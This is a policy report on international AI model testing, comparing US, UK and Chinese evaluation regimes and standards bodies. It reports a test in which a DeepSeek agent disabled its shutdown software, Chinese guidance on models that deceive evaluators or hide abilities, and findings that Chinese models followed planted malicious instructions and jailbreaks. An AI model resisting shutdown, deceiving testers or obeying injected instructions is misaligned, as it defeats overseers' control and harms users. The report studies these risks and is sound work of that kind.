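Some attempts failed because of faults in the tests rather than the models' lack of ability. In one Intercode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Such faults make a model look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look stronger.

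The institutes divided the settings and the analysis among themselves, so the exercise identified several things that could make two laboratories' results differ, but it was not primarily a test of how closely their scores matched. The pilot remains the clearer evidence on that question.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight principles they could all accept, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should match the test conditions to the purpose, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use. They should check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each evaluation separately. Headline findings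 should make sense to non-specialists. Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and reflect realistic conditions, and evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of this. The July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is more useful because it turns the principles into a procedure. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading:

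1. State the purpose of the evaluation and define precisely what it measures.
2. Survey the available benchmarks, inspect individual questions, and check whether the benchmark is too easy or the model may have seen the answers in training.
3. Write a protocol. The scoring must be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
4. Split the tasks into three separate sets: two to five for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result. Don't look at the final set while tuning.
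5. Give each version of the code a number, begin with small runs, and keep complete logs with the model version, provider and settings.
6. Look for faults. The model may have cheated by finding the answers online, refused some tasks, or recognized that it was in a test. The provider may also be running a degraded version of it.
7. Check automatic grades against human grades on a sample, and report the uncertainty.

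Two institutes could follow this procedure and still reproduce the gap between the American and British results on SQuAD 2.0, since the third step allows different prompts, but they would at least have documented the reason. The fourth step makes the final result less precise. If an institute has 100 tasks and keeps 25 for the final result, the margin of error on a score of about 30% grows from 9 percentage points to 18. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

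The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for severe risks. It does not cover red-teaming, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or the problems specific to testing agents, so it would be only a partial guide to the simulated network attack used on Kimi K3. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Neither document sets a pass mark or commits members to accepting each other's findings.

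The February text listed five unsettled questions, and members have since published papers on three of them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore discussed how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model. France considered what to do first with limited time and money, and recommended starting from the decision the test is meant to inform. Canada argued for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or cyberattacks and findings on how to defeat safeguards. The other two questions are whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, and how flexible report templates should be. After meeting in Seoul in July, the members planned to work on further guidance, especially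 on agents.

### China's counterpart

China launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described it four months later as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government.

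The association is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. In Paris, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented the association as the equivalent of other countries' safety institutes and said it had government support, but its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

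CnAISDA did not test models itself. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In their view, the government had political reasons for setting up a coalition. It did not have to choose one institution over its rivals, and it could join discussions abroad without imposing new safety requirements on developers at home. The word order in the name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

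Several of the member institutions do test models, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, although Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. China therefore had testers who could take part in a joint exercise, even if the association couldn't run one. This information dates from June 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the association does at the end of 2026. Singer and colleagues thought that CnAISDA might later lead to more testing capacity within the government.

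The documents from the association's launch suggest that it was interested in cooperation. It proposed that safety institutes around the world share best practices, with the UN as the central forum, and that governments and scientists set early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks. The Network's public accounts of its San Diego and Seoul meetings don't mention an invitation to China or a Chinese observer, but they also don't name every outside guest, so someone from a Chinese institution may have attended.

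Outside the Network, individual members have had contact with Chinese institutions. The British institute has approached Chinese organizations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. Working with the academy would be legally awkward for the United States, because the Commerce Department has put it on the Entity List of organizations subject to export restrictions.

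## How the United States and China each test models, and what happens when one tests the other's

China requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public, mostly for the content of their answers, and sets a pass mark. The United States requires no test. Its government testers concentrate on dangerous abilities such as hacking, and American developers take part voluntarily. Since September 2025, those testers have also published evaluations of Chinese models.

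### The American system

The American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST. Its stated role has hardly changed since SSTI, an American innovation policy group, listed its tasks in 2025. It is still industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. All its evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models date from when it was called CAISI.

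CAISI gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release review in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST says CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluation during procurement by the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. Procurement gives the government some influence over developers without a new law.

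The body also builds tests with private companies. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, called DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The partners keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

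President Trump added a second route to early access on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. He had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May. The Next Web describes that draft as requiring a 90-day review, but techyes, relying on The New York Times, says it called for voluntary sharing 14 to 90 days before release. Both say the signed order is voluntary and gives the government at most 30 days.

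The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Government testers could therefore see a model more than 30 days before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". TechTarget (2026) expected these to be mainly models that find and exploit software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. TechTarget also questioned whether the arrangement would be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts.

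CAISI's role in this is unclear. TechTarget lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among several bodies working on the benchmarks, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine forecast that the process might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. If intelligence officials ran the tests instead, other countries' institutes would probably learn much less about the methods.

### The Chinese system

The binding part of the Chinese system dates from August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering it to people in China.

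China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the assessment in a technical document in February 2024. The company, or a firm it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. These include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Human reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

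China therefore has a pass mark with legal force, which UK AISI and CAISI lacked when they tested Kimi K3. But it covers very little of what those institutes were looking for. The 2024 document tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but sets no test for any of these.

The duty also applies to services offered to the public in China, not to the weights a company publishes for the rest of the world. A registered chatbot may have filters that a foreign laboratory does not get when it downloads the weights, so Chinese testers may examine a model with filters while American testers examine the same model without them.

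TC260 covers the more severe dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. The second edition, from September 2025, gave more space to loss of control than the first. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes a version dated September 14, 2026, which the committee drafted under the regulator's supervision. That version covers models that obtain permissions or resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. These behaviors are close to the Seoul ministers' description of a model that evades human oversight, although China did not sign their statement.

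The companies have published few results on any of these dangers. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models released by nine large Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to Arab48's summary of a Reuters report. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by the time of release. SemiAnalysis didn't count general statements that a company had tested a model, or results for a different version of the model. Excluding other versions lowers the percentage for companies that release many sizes of one model. Outsiders therefore have few results to check. SemiAnalysis also cautioned that unpublished tests may exist, so the figure doesn't measure how much Chinese developers test.

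Independent testers in China have begun to publish their results. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fangcun used the same public interface as any customer. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The gap suggests that the model was trying to finish its task rather than to preserve itself, though Fangcun noted that it often seemed to recognize the tests.

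### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI tests Chinese models because the Trump administration directed it to in the AI Action Plan. The plan also directs CAISI to assess security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in what the administration calls adversary AI systems.

| Chinese model | Published | American models in the comparison | Main capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
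| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with a six-month-old American model overall, and a four-month-old one on cyber |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Leading models, unnamed | 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% |

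The Commerce Department presented the first evaluation as a national victory. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, calls it a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and concludes that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The testers examined three models from one Chinese company, too few to support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Lutnick's comments give Chinese readers an obvious reason to distrust the measurements, even though the comments don't affect their accuracy.

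The later reports are more restrained and explain more of the method. To calculate how far a model lags, CAISI uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. It can then look for the date when American models reached the tested model's level.

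On that scale, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time.

A single number for ability hides differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but solved only 32% of a set of hacking challenges, while Opus solved 46%. CAISI reasonably gave its five subject areas equal weight, but a suite with more mathematics would have shown a shorter lag. CAISI fixed the suite in advance, so it couldn't pick benchmarks because the Chinese model did badly on them.

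CAISI read DeepSeek's published scores as a claim that V4 was level with American models only two months older. But in its technical paper, DeepSeek put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted, which is much closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months.

Part of the remaining difference comes from tests that DeepSeek could not run. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro came within 7 points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it was 34 points behind. V4 Pro may have seen the public problems in training. However, the American GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. PortBench may instead be harder and so better at separating strong models. A private test protects against cheating, but DeepSeek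 can't check the result.

Results shift a little between runs even on public tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later reports 24% for GLM-5.2. Neither publication explains the difference, which is small compared with the lead of the best American models.

CAISI took some care to let GLM-5.2 perform well. It used the settings recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments), and reproduced two of the company's scores to rule out errors. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

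### Safeguards, and which version to test

The 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST.

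GLM-5.2 did better nine months later. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although an automated system searching for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models. CAISI also found that it refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with jailbreaks. These results show that not all Chinese models resist hijacking poorly, but they don't measure a trend, because the tests and the developer differ from those in 2025.

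GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was presented. When CAISI asked it to build working attacks for ten software flaws without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused in up to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would do badly on it while posing little danger.

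CAISI tested the safeguards of American models with the filters the public gets. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without additional filters, as a company or a criminal hosting GLM-5.2 might. Someone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so CAISI regards its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a separate evaluation of GLM-5.2 that also found the model only a few months behind in ability but much further behind in safety.

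### The British cyber tests

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* appeared in July 2026 and had a narrower scope than CAISI's reports. The institute gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually required ten years' experience. The institute also tested both models on "The Last Ones", the simulated network later used to test Kimi K3.

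| Model | Short tasks: comparable to | Simulated network: comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

UK AISI summarized this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treated the network results as weaker evidence because they came from only a few simulated networks, and because a model may stall if it lacks hacking skill or if it loses track of a long task. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

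CAISI had also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes used mostly different tasks, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The results are not fully independent, because CAISI runs its agent tests on Inspect, software that the British institute built.

The two institutes give very different impressions of cost, mostly because they chose different American models for comparison. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When it compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with the inexpensive GPT-5.4 mini, the Chinese model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. In the British tests, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, at advertised prices. The British comparison is more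 relevant to security, because an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Soon afterwards, its joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI partly answered this. Kimi K3 got six steps further in the network attack than GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11 on average. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models. Those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary, and they did not name the American models, so an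 outsider can't easily estimate how many months behind Kimi K3 is.

### How Washington reads the results

Measured gaps between American and Chinese models have not settled the argument in Washington about how close China is. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she wrote that people keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. She thinks the anxiety comes less from benchmarks than from misleading claims about other Chinese advantages.

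Some in Congress also doubt that testing could ever clear a Chinese model. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that such models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, and the chairmen compared them to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The technical point is sound, since a benchmark could easily miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions, but it also applies to American models. A common testing regime would have little to offer anyone who thinks no test result could count in a Chinese model's favour.

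### Chinese tests of American models, and the overlap

Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which compared Chinese and American models on seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. The researchers set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" at which developers should stop. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. Concordia AI, which worked with the laboratory on the underlying framework, began publishing its own comparisons of Chinese, American and European models later that year.

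These tests cover models that are now well over a year old. They were done as research and do not affect whether a company may release a model in China. A Chinese laboratory that tests a closed American model through its public interface may record a refusal where CAISI, testing with the outer filters switched off, would find that the model can do the task.

| Subject | Chinese testing | American testing |
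|---|---|---|
| Political content | Required for registration; content against "core socialist values" counts as a failure | CAISI counts agreement with Communist Party talking points as censorship |
| Cyberattacks | Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAISI, partly with UK AISI |
| Biological and chemical dangers | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI | CAISI's safeguard tests; DualChem |
| Resisting shutdown, deceiving testers | Fangcun AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory; listed in the national framework | Absent from CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models |

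Political content is the one subject on which the two governments' requirements conflict. In CAISI's test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A developer that lowered the Chinese-language figure to please American testers could fail China's registration test.

The Chinese framework and Chinese testers have publicly gone further on loss of control than CAISI has in its reports on Chinese models. The two countries' tests are most alike on cyberattacks, because both sides have tried to measure the same ability, though with different tasks. A Chinese institute could not repeat CAISI's test with PortBench, but ExploitBench is public, so the institute could test the same downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on the same 41 software flaws and compare its score with CAISI's.

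## The formal standards bodies, where both countries have a seat

To turn a public test such as ExploitBench into an international standard, someone would have to write down the method and get other countries to approve the text. ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017, and the United States and China both vote in it. Both countries also belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that writes standards for telecommunications and now for AI.

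### How the joint committee makes a standard

Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a full international standard goes through five stages:

1. A national standards body or a partner organization proposes a project. The active members, called participating members, vote on it, and enough of them must supply experts.
2. The experts write a working draft and must reach consensus before it can go further.
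3. National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the experts revise it. Consensus at this stage means the absence of sustained opposition, so it doesn't require unanimity.
4. All ISO members have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a draft international standard, as ISO (2020) explains in a guide for its members.
5. ISO and the IEC publish the standard. The committee's leaders can first add a final two-month vote.

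According to ISO, a draft passes the fourth-stage vote if at least two thirds of the participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose 36 participating members and four other countries vote. If 26 participating members approve, ten object and one of the other four countries also objects, the draft fails despite 72% support among participating members, because 11 of the 40 votes are negative. China and the United States have one vote each, so neither can pass or block a draft without allies.

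Other organizations can comment and send experts but have no vote. ISO's list of these partners includes the ITU, the European Commission and MLCommons, a US-based consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, but not the Network of government testing institutes. A national body could still appoint someone from its country's institute as an expert, but the Network has no formal way to bring its joint exercises into the committee's work.

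A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that continued for three years, the tasks would become roughly 35 to 500 times as large. A set of hacking tasks chosen at the proposal stage would probably be too easy by publication. Rules on how to report the token limit or the number of attempts would stay useful for longer, so the committee is better suited to writing those rules than to maintaining the tests.

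The process is also far too slow to decide on a particular release. The national vote alone takes 12 weeks, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of the model's release.

### A management standard and a testing standard

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's best-known standard, in December 2023. It applies to any organization that develops, sells or uses AI. The organization must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and reduce risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard.

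An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not what a particular model can do. If Moonshot applied for one, an auditor could ask whether the company had considered the risk of cyberattacks, who was responsible for that risk and what records they kept. The auditor wouldn't have to test Kimi K3 on a simulated network, and the standard doesn't set a number of completed attacks at which the company must hold back the model, so two companies could earn certificates while tolerating very different levels of danger.

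ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, is closer to a test method. It describes how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. Suppose a filter examines 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam. It flags 80 messages, 60 of them correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all emails sorted correctly | (60 + 880) ÷ 1,000 | 94% |
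| Precision: share of flagged emails that are spam | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |
| Recall: share of spam that the filter catches | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |

A company that advertised only the first number would be hiding that its filter misses 40% of the spam. Shared definitions make such claims comparable, but the buyer still decides how much missed spam is acceptable. TS 4213 has no test or pass mark for dangerous capabilities. The committee is extending the work to other tasks, such as recommendation. It has also started a separate series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119, with one planned part on red-teaming.

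### China's committee and its projects

China prepares its positions in a national committee that mirrors SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute hosts the committee's secretariat. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended the committee's standards week in December 2025. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes the event. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards and promotes European ones in China, so it is well informed but has its own interests.

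More than 100 Chinese experts were registered with the international committee, and some led its working groups on data and on the computational characteristics of AI systems. Chinese experts had also led work on six published documents and were leading work on five more.

| Published document led by Chinese experts | Year | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of computational approaches for AI | 2021 | Technical report |
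| Assessing classification performance (TS 4213) | 2022 | Technical specification |
| Controllability of automated AI systems (TS 8200) | 2024 | Technical specification |
| Data quality, part 4 | 2024 | International standard |
| Reference architecture of knowledge engineering | 2024 | International standard |
| Overview of machine learning computing devices | 2024 | Technical report |

Only two of the six are full international standards. A technical specification is more provisional, and the committee can approve it without the wider national vote. A technical report only provides information. The six are a small part of the committee's output, since ISO says 58 of its standards contribute to the UN's development goals.

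TS 8200 is the most directly relevant to frontier risks, because it deals with how people keep or regain control of an automated system. But it is a framework for designers and includes nothing like Fangcun's experiment, in which a DeepSeek model disabled the software meant to shut it down. The most relevant of the five unfinished projects is guidance on risks from generative AI. The other four cover describing machine learning models, measuring performance, efficient training and adding knowledge to pretrained models.

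The committee's stated aims for 2026 were to lead international work on generative AI risks and to strengthen ties with other standards bodies, including the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). According to SESEC, those ties were meant to create "more global exposure and opportunities for Chinese products".

Yang Lei, an official at the institute that runs the secretariat, also said that Chinese developers had relied on foreign chips, models and testing methods, but that he expected China to supply all of these itself. That could make a common testing regime harder to build, even if Chinese experts remained active in Geneva.

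### American participation and policy

The United States holds the secretariat of SC 42 through ANSI, a private non-profit organization. A secretariat must act neutrally, but it manages the documents and ballots, so Americans can follow every project closely. Unlike ANSI, China's national member is a government agency. The US government influences the American position through the experts it sends and the research it funds, while companies do much of the work.

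In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration treated standards bodies as a place to compete with China. It gave the Commerce and State Departments much the same aims in these bodies as CAISI has in the Network, including countering authoritarian influence. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The United States still takes part in the bodies' work. In 2025 NIST began preparing early drafts for them, including one on testing AI systems.

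NIST has less influence over the government's early access to frontier models. Tanner and colleagues note that Executive Order 14409 puts the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency in charge and requires them only to consult NIST. Some of the government's most relevant experience with frontier models may therefore never reach the people who write standards.

### The ITU's benchmarks

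ITU standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a government makes them compulsory. Many technical ones go through a fast procedure: a study group consents to a text, which becomes a standard after a comment period unless members raise objections that need more work. The ITU's first general benchmark standard for foundation models, F.748.44, was approved in March 2025, less than eight weeks after consent and about nine months after it was registered as a project.

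Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks, so the term includes frontier models. The contents of ITU's standard F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), list six things to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Two laboratories could use the standard to compare how well chatbots answer questions, but none of the six is a dangerous ability, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon.

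A broader standard, F.748.77, took longer. The ITU registered the project in August 2023 and approved the text in December 2025. Four Chinese institutions had submitted the request for consent. ITU (2025) lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) first, and the others were China Mobile, Zhejiang Lab and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes the assessment procedure in F.748.77. Evaluators define what they need to know, prepare the data and equipment, run the tests and analyze the results, which they may then publish. They assess functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and suitability for real use. Security includes whether a model withstands hostile inputs and works safely once in service. A model could do both well and still be very good at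 attacking other people's networks. In CADE's account, the procedure sets no common level that a model must reach.

The ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* presents this work mainly as helping companies test and choose products. That is a reasonable job for a telecommunications agency, but it is different from deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

### CAICT's call to share evaluation resources

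Severe risks have come up in ITU discussions. At talks on trustworthy AI testing in 2025, one group of participants wanted continued dialogue on frontier model security testing, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The agency held another workshop on July 8, 2026, during its AI for Good summit in Geneva. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) lists evaluation methods, global benchmarking and ways to cooperate on standards among the agenda items. The organizers called the workshop an open, exploratory discussion.

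At the same summit, CAICT launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a call for organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. As a member of CnAISDA, CAICT has testing experience and official connections.

The initiative proposed cooperation but did not oblige any government to accept another's results. Pooling benchmarks could still be useful. If CAICT and a Network member ran the same public test on the same open-weight model and published their code, they could check whether their scores agreed, much as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024. A shared collection of general knowledge questions would be easier to assemble but reveal much less about the dangers that worry governments.

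A second workshop, on July 10, focused on benchmarking and automated testing. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) reports that participants heard about a Central Asian "sandbox" for AI benchmarking, run by two Russian universities and a regional communications organization. The topics included declining model performance and automatically written test scripts, both practical concerns for a telecoms operator.

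Governments continued to support the ITU's role in November, when 179 member states met in Doha and agreed on priorities that include developing international AI standards and best practices to make communications technology more efficient and resilient, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). They also re-elected the agency's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). The United States and China both won seats on the ITU's governing council for 2027 to 2030.

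### Does China gain an industrial advantage?

Good evidence supports the American complaint about China's motives. SESEC concluded that China treats AI standards as a core tool of industrial and technology policy, and Chinese officials are open about this. In December 2025 Xie Shaofeng, the industry ministry's chief engineer, told the ministry's AI standards committee to speed up product development and support a strong industry. That committee is separate from the national committee that mirrors SC 42.

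That committee has also shown how a domestic standard can move abroad. It prepared a benchmark for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines with physical bodies, and got the ITU to start an international project on the same subject. SESEC reported that CAICT had already used the benchmark to test products from six companies. If the ITU approves a similar text and foreign buyers ask for it, those companies will have a head start.

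But a leading role in writing a standard doesn't make anyone use it, and some of the clearest evidence comes from China. Chinese experts lead the international project on generative AI risks, and engineers from Alibaba Cloud contribute to it. Engineers from the company also proposed a Chinese national standard based on the project's framework. One of them said at the standards week that the international specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China and would need substantial changes, so the national standard would probably not count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international one was finished.

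China's 2025 standard for assessing risk management had similarly borrowed the international description of the process but added its own grades and requirements. European standards bodies are also writing standards to support the AI Act, and approved the first in 2026. Standards bodies in large markets can take what they find useful from an international text and change the rest. Smaller countries with few testers of their own are more likely to rely on it as written, so Chinese influence on the text could matter more there. The number of committee posts and projects doesn't measure how often that happens.

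A company gains most from a standard when competitors have to make their products compatible with its technology or pay for its patents, as happened in mobile telephony. A definition of recall or a procedure for reporting test results gives a company much less power over competitors. Concern about industrial advantage is therefore a weak reason to exclude Chinese experts from work on test methods, but a good reason to check whether a proposed benchmark favors particular products.

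Standards for AI agents could have larger commercial effects, because they may determine which companies' agents can identify each other and work together. China was preparing nine national guidance documents on agents at the end of 2025. The ITU has set up a focus group on agents, with a first meeting planned for Paris in November 2026. Speakers at the Brookings discussion in July thought the United States and China might split over agent standards.

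## The UN General Assembly and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The United States and China each have one vote in the UN General Assembly, as they do in the standards bodies. The Assembly writes political texts rather than technical ones. Between March 2024 and August 2025 it adopted four resolutions that led to a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All four passed without a vote, which means no government objected strongly enough to demand one, though some may have disliked the text.

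| Resolution | Who led the negotiations | Content on standards or testing |
|---|---|---|
| 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Encouragement to test AI systems for risks before deployment, in internationally compatible ways |
| 78/311, July 2024 | China | Concerned with help for developing countries rather than testing |
| 79/1, September 2024, which includes the Global Digital Compact | Sweden and Zambia, for the Compact | A call for standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards |
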